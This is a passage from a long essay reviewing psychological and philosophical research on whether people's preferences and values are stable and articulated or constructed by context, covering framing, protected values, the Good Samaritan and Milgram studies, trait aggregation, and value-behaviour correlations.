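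But people who learn to be consistent may be inventing a preference and then sticking to it, as the students did when they based an orderly set of prices on an arbitrary number. To test whether practice uncovers preferences or creates them, an experimenter could randomly assign novices to two groups that practice with the same options and feedback in different orders. If both groups end with much the same ranking, practice probably uncovered an existing preference. If each group settles on a different ranking and keeps it, practice created the preference. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott concedes that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but says economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. That is a good reason to use the theory, but it is not evidence that preferences exist before people discover them.

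Itamar Simonson, who studies marketing, defends stable preferences while accepting that context often shapes choice. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, he argues that much of the evidence for this reflects how hard it is to judge absolute amounts and trade-offs. Few people know whether 1.2 cubic feet is a good size for a microwave oven, so they compare it with the other ovens on the page. He thinks people also have inherent preferences that context does not determine, even for products that do not exist yet, and that these matter most when people experience the product itself. Research Live's *Why do I like pillows?* gives everyday examples, such as a liking for heavy metal or for facing forwards on a train.

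Simonson also thinks that researchers chose methods likely to produce context effects, according to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper. Some of those effects have since failed to replicate, which supports him. Critics replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) that "inherent" is unclear, that a constructed preference can be stable, and that context can change an experience as well as people's predictions of it. The last point weakens the appeal to experience, since a pillow may really feel better to sleep on if the shop called it luxurious.

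Any result is compatible with an inherent preference that a person has not noticed and that context can hide. Testing Simonson's view therefore requires predictions made in advance. For example, a person's reactions to foods she has tasted in one setting should predict her reactions to new foods in another setting better than the labels or the people she is eating with do. If they did not, even after she had eaten the foods several times, there would be little reason to believe in the inherent preference.

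### How hard choices settle preferences

Hoeffler and Ariely think both camps are right some of the time, because newcomers construct their preferences and experience then stabilises them. In one of their studies, 39 students each made 12 choices, every time picking one of three microwave ovens from a pool of six, and then rated all six. A choice counted as a violation if the student later rated a rejected oven higher than the chosen one. Violations fell from 60% of the first six choices to 49% of the last six. Students also chose faster as they went on, and grew more confident about how much price, capacity and power mattered to them.

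A student choosing at random would have contradicted their own ratings in a little under two-thirds of the choices. The early choices were therefore barely better than chance, and about half still conflicted with the ratings after practice. Some of the remaining conflicts may come from the difference between choosing and rating, which can produce preference reversals by itself.

Another study tested 84 students' preferences among unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and the number of points they earned, which determined most of the students' pay. Some students began with 20 hard choices between noises. Others began with 20 easy ones, in which the options were identical except that one earned fewer points. A third group only heard the noises, and a fourth only read about them. Everyone then made 45 hard choices and rated the options. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that the early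 hard choices produced more stable preferences, but the groups' total numbers of violations did not differ significantly. The clearer result was that students who began with easy choices later expressed the strongest preferences, and those who began with hard ones the weakest. How sure someone feels is therefore a poor guide to whether she has an articulated value.

Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish this settling from acquiring a taste. Most people dislike their first beer, start with sweet, light ones and later prefer bitter ones. A drinker who comes to like bitterness has changed what he wants, whereas the students were becoming more precise about what they wanted. The discovered preference hypothesis easily explains the students, but it can explain the drinker only by claiming that he liked bitter beer all along. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues,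 2008) examines the stability of preferences produced by making a decision and concludes that they are temporary.

### What a question tells the person who answers it

Inconsistent answers can be reasonable if the wording of the question carries information. Suppose that Ruth needs an operation, and her surgeon can say either that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die. The statements are equivalent, so the principle of description invariance requires her to respond to both the same way. But *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) points out that speakers do not pick descriptions at random. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, and more likely to mention survival if a treatment saves more lives than the usual one.

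Suppose surgeons mention survival 80% of the time when an operation is safer than the alternatives and 40% of the time when it is more dangerous, and otherwise mention deaths (both figures are invented). Ruth initially thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If she hears about survival, the probability that the operation is the safer option rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. If she hears about deaths, it falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. She should therefore like the operation better when she hears about survival, even though she wants to live just as much in both cases.

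McKenzie and colleagues extend the argument to defaults, which people read as recommendations, and to the set of options on offer. In one experiment, people proposed salaries for applicants for a job that required a fictitious programming language. Candidate A had better grades and had written 10 programs in the language, while candidate B had written 70. People who saw both candidates offered B more, but among people who saw only one candidate, A got the higher offers. Someone who sees only B can't tell whether 70 programs is a lot. To test this explanation, Sher and McKenzie asked participants how much experience they thought was typical. They then gave each person's estimate to a new participant, who judged a single candidate. The new participants' offers showed the same reversal, so a difference in beliefs was enough to produce it. In a separate study of framing, blocking such inferences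 weakened the framing effect.

This explanation does not account for the reversals between bets. The experimenters stated every probability and payoff, and people learn nothing more about a bet by choosing it than by pricing it. It also fails for the students whose offers followed their social security numbers, because a person's own number is no guide to what a keyboard is worth. The noise experiment by the same researchers is less clear, since an experimenter who mentions 50 cents may seem to be hinting at how bad the noise is, although the participants had just heard it themselves.

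Where the explanation works, Ruth's changing answers are rational. It also gives the latent-variable view some support, because a stable wish can produce changing answers. McKenzie and colleagues accept that people construct preferences at least some of the time, and they argue that construction can be coherent, without claiming that the answers existed beforehand.

### Stable prices

Choices looked more trustworthy than prices in the gambling studies, but prices can also look more trustworthy than choices. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* reports 22 studies in which context moved stated prices less than it moved choices. In one study, some people chose between two macarons and three macarons delivered a week later. When the two macarons would arrive immediately, 43% chose the three, and when the two would arrive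 in 51 weeks, 88% did. Other people stated what they would pay for each option. Excluding those who named equal prices, 76% would pay more for the three macarons in the first case and 88% in the second.

The proposed explanation is that naming a price makes people think of what similar things cost elsewhere, so the options in front of them have less influence. If so, the difference should appear only when at least one feature of the options is related to market prices, such as quantity, rather than yogurt flavour. In a similar study of home cleaning, delay barely affected the prices people named, because nearly everyone would pay more for six cleanings than for three.

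This stability is poor evidence of an articulated value. Different people priced the near and the distant deliveries, and the two groups may have agreed because both knew roughly how shops charge. That knowledge would keep prices steady even if nobody had a settled view about waiting for macarons. The students who priced unfamiliar keyboards had less of this knowledge, which may be why an arbitrary number changed their prices so much.

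### Values people cannot defend

Ruth answers "honesty and kindness" at once, as one would expect of articulated values. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that many values resemble truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and rarely questions. They predicted that people would lack reasons for their values, so looking for reasons would change those values. Participants who analysed their reasons for particular values changed them, but only if the researchers had not supplied supporting arguments. Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, found that people who had first prepared a defence of equality were less persuaded by a message attacking it than people who had prepared nothing.

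This does not show that the values were absent, since someone can hold a belief firmly for decades without ever needing an argument for it. The changes may also concern words more than priorities, because asking someone how important "equality" is to her does not reveal what she would give up for it. In the Opinion Science interview *Values with Greg Maio*, Maio remarks that people agree on equality in the abstract but disagree about how to achieve it and where it matters. Similarly, Ruth has an answer about honesty before anyone asks, but it does not settle whether honesty covers mileage.

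A person's ranking of values may be more useful to know than the importance of each value alone. Howes and Gifford (2009), in *Stable or dynamic value importance?*, sent 276 residents a description of a realistic environmental dispute in which two values conflicted. The importance people gave the values varied with the situation, but it tended to vary less for those who already ranked one clearly above the other. This result partly supports both views, since some people already have a ranking when they face the question and others form one from the situation.

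### Values people refuse to trade

Some people say that no economic gain could justify cutting down an old-growth forest. Psychologists call this a protected value, one its holder refuses to trade for any amount of anything else. If people meant such statements literally, protected values would be the most articulated values, because they would settle every trade-off involving them in advance.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, suspected that many protected values are overgeneralisations, like agreeing that all apples are red without thinking of green ones. They read 50 students a list of 13 situations, such as building a water system with lead pipes, and asked whether each could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. The students ruled out 57% of the situations. When asked to think of benefits that would change their minds, they could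 do so for about half of the refusals, but they withdrew only about 10% of them.

Results were stronger in an online experiment with 63 people. The share of protected answers fell from 48% to 34% on the items for which participants had to look for counterexamples, and stayed at about 46% on the others. People could also handle conflicts between two protected values. When 52 other people considered cutting one government programme to spare another, they called a given cut morally wrong in only 34% of the cases where they regarded both programmes as protected.

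Baron and Leshner then asked people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill a few consumers or wipe out wild species. In some cases, participants said the wheat would be acceptable only if it caused no harm, or unacceptable even then. Yet they approved it in 43% of those cases if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, compared with under 8% if the chance was one in ten. People may treat tiny probabilities as zero, so a further experiment varied the amount of harm. The amount affected participants' answers, though it should not matter to someone with an absolute prohibition.

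Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", which seems too harsh given how few students withdrew their refusals in the interviews. A person who would risk one species in ten million cases may still refuse every realistic offer for a forest. She gave the forest a high priority before the question, but the words "no matter how great the benefits" come from the questionnaire. The challenges may also have hinted at the answer the experimenters expected, since the online participants read that people could possibly imagine sufficient benefits "if they tried to do so". The wheat experiment gave no such hint, so its results are better evidence that the refusals have limits.

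Decision Research's *Choices and Preferences* describes Robin Gregory's work on distinguishing trade-offs that people merely find difficult from those that are truly taboo. The distinction matters to anyone acting on people's answers, because help with the decision may be useful when a trade-off is difficult, but others must respect a refusal when it is taboo.

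## Consistency of behaviour across situations

People can easily say on a questionnaire that they would never trade away a forest, so researchers have also watched what people do when honesty or kindness requires a sacrifice. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody would find out. According to Darley and Batson's *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Hartshorne and May found that a child who was honest in one situation was not particularly likely to be honest in another.

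The correlation that psychologists usually quote from these tests is 0.23. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, compares that figure with what people expect. Kunda and Nisbett asked people to suppose that one person had been more honest than another in one situation, and to estimate the chance that the same person would be more honest in the next. The typical answer was about 80%. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance is

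1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

which is only 57% for a correlation r of 0.23. An 80% chance would require a correlation of about 0.81. For extrovert behaviour, people guessed a correlation of 0.92 and researchers measured 0.08.

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed many studies of behavioural consistency and concluded that correlations between behaviour in different situations rarely exceed about 0.30. At a correlation of 0.30, the person who ranks higher of two in one situation also ranks higher in another only about 60% of the time. Many psychologists read the book as an attack on the idea of personality, though Mischel later complained that readers had misread him as saying that people show no consistencies.

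These figures do not refute the latent-variable view, because in the invented examples of Ruth's acts, one general disposition produced the same low average correlation between single acts as three unrelated settings did.

### Hurry, authority and a coin

Darley and Batson tested 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, once each, in December 1970. An assistant asked each student to prepare a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on careers for seminary graduates, and sent him to the next building to record it. The assistant told some students that they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. The experimenters had placed a man in a doorway along the route, where he sat slumped, coughed twice and groaned as each student passed.

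In Darley and Batson's study, five of the eight students with time to spare helped (63%), if only by telling someone about the man, as did ten of the 22 who had gone straight over (45%) and one of the ten in a hurry (10%). With such small groups, the true rate among hurried students could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to over 40%. Of the students about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, so Darley and Batson conclude that the topic did not increase helping, but a study of 40 people could easily miss a real effect of that size.

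In Darley and Batson's Good Samaritan study, none of the three measures of religiosity predicted who would help. Hurry did, but its correlation with helping was only −0.37, not much stronger than the limit of about 0.30 that Mischel gave for personality measures. Hurry, the three religiosity measures and the topic of the talk participants were about to give together accounted for about 18% of the variation in who helped.

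Milgram's obedience experiments were much larger, with 780 participants across 23 versions. An experimenter told the participant to give another person, the "learner", a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) brings together the results, and the table gives some of them.

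| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Learner mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner mentions heart trouble, different actors | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Baseline: learner cries out in the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
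| Experimenter leaves, giving a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative of the participant | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

In Milgram's experiments, changing only the actors moved the obedience rate by 15 points, so small differences between versions mean little. Across 21 of the versions, Haslam and colleagues found that eight features reliably affected obedience, including how close the learner was, whether the participant knew him, and whether the experimenter was present and consistent. The participant's sex, the learner's heart trouble, and moving the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport had no reliable effect.

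Most of the features that affected obedience bear on what a participant owes the experimenter or the learner, so someone with fixed values could reasonably respond to them. Physical closeness is harder to explain that way, because a shock does the same harm through a wall. *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Dominic Packer's meta-analysis of eight versions, found that participants were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. His increasingly loud expressions of pain after that point had no such effect. Those who stopped may have been responding more to his withdrawal of consent than to his suffering.

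Haslam and colleagues say that replications of Milgram's findings have had mixed results, and that archival research has uncovered troubling discrepancies between what he published and what his staff did. A study guide, RemNote's *Milgram experiment*, reports that Thomas Blass's review of replications found obedience rates between 28% and 91%, with no trend over time. Some participants may also have suspected that the shocks were fake. This possibility makes the absolute rates doubtful, but suspicion could explain the differences between versions of the experiment only if it also varied between them.

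In the third famous study, published in 1972, Isen and Levin left a dime in the return slot of a public telephone for some callers but not others, then had a woman drop a folder of papers in front of each caller. Fourteen of the 16 callers who found a dime helped her, compared with one of the 25 who found none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes that this study had replication problems, although many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. In Isen and Levin's 1975 follow-up, callers found a lost letter. *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records that Weyant and Clark repeated the follow-up a year later and found that people who had found a dime posted the letter no more often than the others.

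Similar claims that small nudges change moral conduct have replicated poorly. An influential experiment reported that people cheated less after recalling the Ten Commandments. When many laboratories repeated it with 5,786 participants, the pooled effect was close to zero and slightly in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Replications & Reversals*, a crowdsourced list that volunteers have checked inconsistently.

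These failures matter for choosing between the two views because the views differ most over details that do not change the stakes for any value. A coin in a slot is such a detail, whereas being late for someone who is waiting or receiving an order from a scientist does change the stakes. Alfano makes a similar point about character in *A plague on both your houses*, where he argues that the effects that seemed to show people ignoring reasons altogether are the ones that replicate worst. But the context-bound view can be true even if people do not respond to every trivial cue. On shard theory, for example, people obey because they have been rewarded for it for years, and they have no comparable history with finding a dime.

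### The argument against broad traits

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used these experiments to argue that most people lack character traits of the traditional kind. By a broad trait, such as compassion, they mean a disposition that reliably shows itself in every sort of situation that calls for it. Simplified from the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, the argument is:

1. If most people had broad traits, careful experiments would find most people behaving as those traits require in a wide range of relevant situations.
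2. Experiments find instead that minor features of the situation strongly affect whether people behave that way.
3. So most people do not have broad traits.

Doris allows that people have "local" traits, which are stable but apply only to narrow situations. For example, someone could be reliably helpful after finding a coin and reliably unhelpful otherwise. He also thinks that good and bad local traits commonly coexist in one person, who might be consistently honest with friends but dishonest when reporting mileage.

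Harman also offers an explanation of why broad traits seem obvious. Observers tend to infer a disposition from an act even when the circumstances would explain it, a mistake that Gilbert and Malone call the correspondence bias. If this is why people believe in broad traits, their confidence is poor evidence that such traits exist. *The Fundamental Attribution Error and Harman's Case against Character Traits* replies that there are good reasons to doubt that this error, found in laboratory studies, is widespread in ordinary judgments of people.

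Defenders of character have attacked the first premise by questioning what the experiments measure. Gopal Sreenivasan, in *Errors about errors* (2002), accepts the data for the sake of argument but denies that the experimental situations adequately test anyone's traits. Rachana Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), argues that the experiments test for isolated habits of stereotyped behaviour, whereas a virtue is a disposition to judge, feel and act appropriately in light of one's other concerns. On her account, conduct that looks inconsistent to an observer may be consistent by the person's own standards. Ruth's mileage would be an example if she sincerely thinks that padding it isn't lying.

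Other defenders say the experiments put two good dispositions in conflict. Darley and Batson suggest this themselves. Some of their hurried students arrived anxious, apparently torn between helping the man in the doorway and helping the experimenter, who was relying on them. Others did not realise as they passed that he might need help. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver think fear of embarrassment explains much of what happens in such experiments. In one of them, 70% of people who were alone went to help a woman who seemed to have been hurt in the next room, but only 7% did when a stranger beside them did nothing. This fear may well be a broad and stable trait, though not an admirable one.

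The best-known reply accepts that most people lack virtue but holds that a theory of virtue can survive this, since Plato and Aristotle already thought virtue was rare. Doris answers that virtue ethics then loses much of its appeal as a guide to what ordinary people can become. Even if the reply succeeds, it does not support the latent-variable view, which is a claim about ordinary people.

The seminary students and Milgram's participants each faced only one version of the situation, so the results show how average behaviour changes with circumstances. They do not show whether the same individuals stay kinder than others as circumstances change. If hurry made everyone less helpful by a similar amount, helping would fall sharply, but people's ranking by helpfulness would stay the same. Hartshorne and May's tests compared the same children in different situations, so they are much more relevant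 to the dispute over consistency than the more famous experiments.

Alfano criticises both sides. He accuses many defenders of virtue of making it unfalsifiable by offering a new story after each experiment about what the participants must have been thinking. He also reports research in which eight features of situations, such as whether there is a job to do or a chance to deceive someone, explained between 24% and 74% of the variance in behaviour, while broad personality traits explained between 3% and 18% (correlations of about 0.17 to 0.42). He points out that all eight features give people a reason to act. That fits a person with steady values who meets different opportunities, but also one with a separate habit for each kind of opportunity.

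### Averages and single acts

The psychologist Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel that a single act is a poor measure of anything, just as a single question is a poor examination. Suppose each act reflects a person's general level of honesty plus something peculiar to the occasion, and let r be the correlation between any two acts, which is also the share of the variance in one act that comes from the general level. In a total of k acts, the variance from the general level grows with k², while the variance from the occasions grows only with k, because the peculiarities partly cancel out. The share that comes from the general level is therefore

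k²r / (k²r + k(1 − r)) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between the average of k acts and the average of another k acts, which psychologists call the reliability of the average. If single acts have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the reliability of an average of 25 acts is about 0.86. With Hartshorne and May's correlation of 0.23, the average of five tests would have a correlation of 0.60 with the average of another five.

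The same assumptions also determine how well an average predicts one new act. That correlation is the square root of r times the reliability.

| Acts averaged | Correlation with the average of as many other acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The last column can never exceed √0.2, or about 0.45, however many acts an observer has seen, because the occasion accounts for four-fifths of the variance in the new act, and knowing the person cannot reduce that. Someone who has watched Ruth and a colleague in 25 situations each can predict which of them will be more honest over the next 25 and be right about 83% of the time. For the next single situation, the prediction will be right only about 64% of the time.

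Doris quotes Epstein's admission that predicting particular behaviours in particular situations is "usually hopeless". Doris regards this as decisive against virtue, since we expect a courageous person to be brave on the day the ship sinks, and a good average over easy days doesn't guarantee that. The latent-variable view is compatible with this limitation because it requires only that one set of values influence many acts, even if the influence on each act is weak. That is why bundles of acts came closer to passing the natural latent test than single acts did.

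The formula assumes, however, that every pair of acts has the same correlation. An average that mixes contexts can be reliable even if a person's habits in those contexts are unrelated, as with the year-long records of Ruth's conduct. To show consistency across contexts, the average from some contexts has to predict the average from others. Hartshorne and May's correlation of 0.23 is useful because it compares different kinds of test, but it is low enough that habits specific to each context could also have a large influence.

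### Distributions and profiles

In 2001, William Fleeson reported studies in which people recorded several times a day, for two or three weeks, how they had just been behaving. The typical person showed nearly every level of every trait, for example from very withdrawn to very outgoing. But each person's average was almost perfectly stable, and so was how much each person varied. Fleeson therefore proposed treating a trait as a density distribution, a curve that shows how often a person behaves at each level, which keeps both the average and the variation.

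In an invented example, Ruth's candour averages 5 on a seven-point scale and her colleague's averages 4, and each person's candour varies from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 1.5. If we pick one moment from each person's week, the colleague will be more candid about a third of the time. If we average 50 independent moments from each, Ruth will almost certainly have the higher average. Researchers measuring truthfulness in daily life have also found considerable variation both between people and between situations, depending partly on the goals people are pursuing. Alfano takes Fleeson's work to suggest that most people have, at best, traits of low or medium reliability.

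A stable distribution of behaviour may come from the person or from their surroundings. Doris points out that most people encounter a fairly regular range of situations, so their conduct can be regular even if it depends mostly on the situation. Ruth's average candour may stay the same because she sees the same friends and fills in the same form every month. If she changed jobs and her average soon matched that of her new colleagues, her surroundings had probably kept it stable before.

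Mischel, Yuichi Shoda and others looked for stability in how each person's behaviour varied across situations. At a summer camp for children with behavioural problems, they recorded how each child behaved when, for example, a peer teased or approached him or an adult warned him. They summarised each child's behaviour as a list of "if–then" statements, such as "if peers tease him, he becomes verbally aggressive". The children behaved differently from one situation to the next, but each child's pattern of differences was distinctive and fairly stable.

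Suppose one boy responds aggressively to 80% of teasing and 20% of adult warnings, and another to 20% of teasing and 80% of warnings (these figures are invented). Both average 50% across the two situations, so a researcher who looked only at averages would consider them identical. A researcher who compared situations would find that a different boy is more aggressive in each, and might conclude that aggression is not a trait. But someone who knew how each boy responds to each situation could predict both boys' behaviour well.

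Profiles like these give some support to each view. The boy's profile persists over time, as a person's values should. But it consists of separate responses to separate conditions, which is how the context-bound view describes everyone. Mischel and Shoda explain the profiles by a system of beliefs, goals, feelings and expectations, in which each situation activates some elements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this model allows for broad traits but does not imply them, and it may add little to the common-sense idea that people act on their beliefs and desires.

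Whether a person's profile amounts to a set of values depends on how widely each "if" applies. Mischel and Shoda distinguish the features of a situation that an outsider would list, such as being in a bowling alley, from the features that matter to the person, such as being criticised. A man who reacts defensively to criticism in the bowling alley and at the office has one entry in his profile that covers both places, and perhaps a hundred others. If most of his entries are that broad, and a few concerns such as his standing with other people explain them, his profile is close to what psychologists mean by a set of values. If each entry covers only one place and one kind of person, the profile is a list of habits.

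An experimenter could distinguish the two accounts by recording a child's responses to five situations, inferring what he cares about, and predicting his response to a sixth. The prediction would have to be more accurate than one that assumes he will behave like the average child in that situation. The experimenter would also need to test adults, since, as Alfano notes, Mischel's group developed their model with at-risk children.

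## Agreement between stated values and conduct

A person could answer a values questionnaire the same way and behave the same way for thirty years without the answers and the behavior being related. The latent-variable view implies that this should not happen, because it treats both as expressions of one set of values. Evidence for that view therefore has to show that people's answers agree with their conduct, in addition to showing that each is consistent in itself.

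In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod test, which checks whether a method measures the trait it is meant to measure. A researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods, for example honesty and thrift, each by questionnaire and by colleagues' ratings. The two honesty scores should correlate more strongly with each other than the questionnaire's honesty and thrift scores do. If they don't, the questionnaire may mainly measure how people fill in questionnaires.

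Suppose each score is *a* times the characteristic, plus *b* times a response habit specific to the method (such as picking flattering answers), plus noise, with all of these independent and every quantity scaled to a variance of 1. Scores from two methods aimed at honesty then correlate at *a*², while one method's scores for honesty and thrift correlate at *b*². If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, these correlations are 0.36 and 0.16, and the questionnaire passes because the first is higher. If the values of *a* and *b* are swapped, it fails. Scores from taking the questionnaire twice correlate at *a*² + *b*², or 0.52, in both cases, so stable scores do not show that it measures honesty.

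### Thirty-nine measures of risk-taking

Psychologists and economists have measured willingness to take risks in many ways, though it is not quite a value in Schwartz's sense. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 of these measures to 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36, each of whom spent a day at a study centre in Basel or Berlin. Twenty-two were attitude measures, in which people say how much they like risk or how likely they would be to do something dangerous. Eight were activity reports, in which people state how much they smoke, drink or gamble. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst, and most of these tasks paid real money.

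*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later pooled data on 358 measures of the same three kinds. The data came from surveys that followed people over time, with 579,114 respondents in all. The table gives average correlations from both.

| Measures compared | Adults in Basel and Berlin | Pooled surveys |
|---|---|---|
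| Two attitude measures | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Two activity reports | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Two tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Attitude measure and activity report | 0.13 | about 0.1 or less |
| Attitude measure and task | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |
| Activity report and task | 0.03 | about 0.1 or less |

A correlation of 0.1 means one score accounts for 1% of the variance in the other. When Frey and colleagues ranked all participants on each task, the rankings agreed barely more than random rankings would have.

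They nevertheless found a general factor of risk preference. A model with this factor and seven narrower ones explained 31% of the variance in the 39 measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. It explained much of the variance in the attitude measures and activity reports but little or none in the tasks. When 109 participants were retested six months later, their scores on the general factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier ones, compared with an average of 0.46 for the tasks.

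Frey and colleagues conclude that risk preference is a stable trait and note that the factor extends to real activities such as smoking. But this evidence relies on people's own reports of both their preferences and their behavior. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) used separate questions to measure how attracted people were to risk and how often they took it.

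The better defence of self-reports comes from research on impulsivity that Frey and colleagues cite. In a meta-analysis, people's descriptions of their own impulsivity correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, whereas behavioural tasks correlated with those descriptions at only about 0.1. Self-reports also predicted drug use and financial security better than the tasks did. Friends may partly repeat what a person says about herself, but that cannot explain why her self-reports predict her financial security.

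In the pooled surveys, two measures agreed more when they were of the same kind or concerned the same area of life, such as investment or alcohol. Bagaïni and colleagues found that a shared area explained 11.2% of the variation in agreement and a shared kind of measure 7.5%. The multitrait-multimethod test makes a similar comparison. The results suggest that people have somewhat separate attitudes to risk with money, health and so on, rather than one general appetite for risk. Each attitude shows up to some extent across methods, which suggests it is more than a set of responses to particular questionnaires.

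### Value priorities and reported behaviour

Some values in Schwartz's theory are more closely linked to behaviour than others. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found across three studies that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviour. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to it, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. So Ruth's high ranking of benevolence would be a weaker guide to her conduct than a high ranking of stimulation or tradition.

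The evidence from everyday behavior is similarly uneven. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* compared 19 finer-grained values with 209 everyday acts and found a clear pattern of associated acts for four values, a weak pattern for six and no detectable pattern for nine. The weak patterns consisted mostly of things people avoided. For example, people who valued acting independently took part in fewer religious practices. About 200 of the nearly 4,000 correlations would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so a single association of this kind is weak evidence.

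The multitrait-multimethod test also requires that a value predict its own behaviour better than other behaviour. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, 11 of 19 values correlated most strongly with the behaviour that Schwartz's theory assigns to them, compared with about one expected by chance. Two of the remaining values, personal security and caring for others, correlated most strongly with the behaviour of a neighbouring value in the theory, which is a mild failure.

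Most of this research relies on people's own accounts of what they do. According to the introduction to *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, values are more closely related to the behaviour people report in themselves than to their real behaviour or the behaviour others report, because people want to appear consistent. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2017) partly addressed this problem in *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior* by having 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States state their values and rate both their own behaviour and a partner's. The 19 kinds of behaviour were distinguishable in both sets of ratings. Partners' ratings are better evidence than people's own, but they may be influenced by what partners have heard about each other's values.

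Some meta-analyses cover a single topic. Hurst, Dittmar and colleagues (2013), for example, pooled studies of whether materialistic people care and do less about the environment, as earlier work had suggested. Across topics, Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, describe the usual relation as weak to moderate, but suspected that the average hides differences between people. They estimated the correlation separately for people who gave a value more or less importance, and found that it was stronger among those who gave it more. This is plausible, since people who care a lot about tradition have a reason to follow their family's customs, while those who care little may or may not follow them. The study again relied on self-reported behaviour.

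Even a strong correlation would not show whether the values or the conduct came first. Fischer (2017), in *From Values to Behavior and from Behavior to Values*, reviewed studies of public speeches and collective rituals and also found moderately strong links between values and behaviour. But the evidence suggested that people often adjust their values after they have acted or entered a new situation. If Ruth came to value honesty because she had been candid with her friends for years, there is less reason to expect that value to guide her at work.

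### One mouse or five

A few experimenters have compared what people say about a moral choice with what they do when they face one. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave 208 people hypothetical dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Some participants then had to decide whether to let a machine shock five mice or make it shock a single other mouse instead. They did not know that the machine gave no shocks. Others only imagined this choice.

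In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they chose to shock one mouse to spare five others, but did predict how they felt and thought about that decision. Participants who only imagined the mice were twice as likely to refuse as those who had them in front of them. The paper concludes that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for actual behaviour.

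The higher rate of refusal when the mice were imaginary isolates the effect of a real choice fairly well but, like the effect of hurry on the seminary students, it is a difference between group averages. The failure of prediction concerns individuals, but in that comparison the experimenters also changed the victims and the harm. Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had compared real and hypothetical versions in earlier studies, and that the new experiment replaced people with mice. A participant who would never sacrifice one person to save five may see nothing wrong with sacrificing one mouse to save five.

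The data are also noisy because each participant made only one yes-or-no decision. Even with all 208 people in the comparison, the margin of error on a correlation near zero would be about ±0.14, so the study could have missed a weak relation.

Hypothetical answers predicted feelings, which gives the latent-variable view some support. Someone who sincerely thinks it wrong to harm one to spare five might press the button anyway and be troubled by it, in which case her answer still reflected something about her.

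### Noise, norms or no common variable

Weak agreement between stated values and conduct has at least three possible explanations. The measures may be too unreliable to agree, social norms may keep people from acting on their values, or the two kinds of measure may have nothing in common.

Unreliability puts a ceiling on any correlation. If two measures capture exactly the same quantity apart from noise, the correlation between them equals the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate reliabilities of 0.61 for attitude measures and 0.25 for tasks, so noise alone would bring a perfect relation down to

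√(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39.

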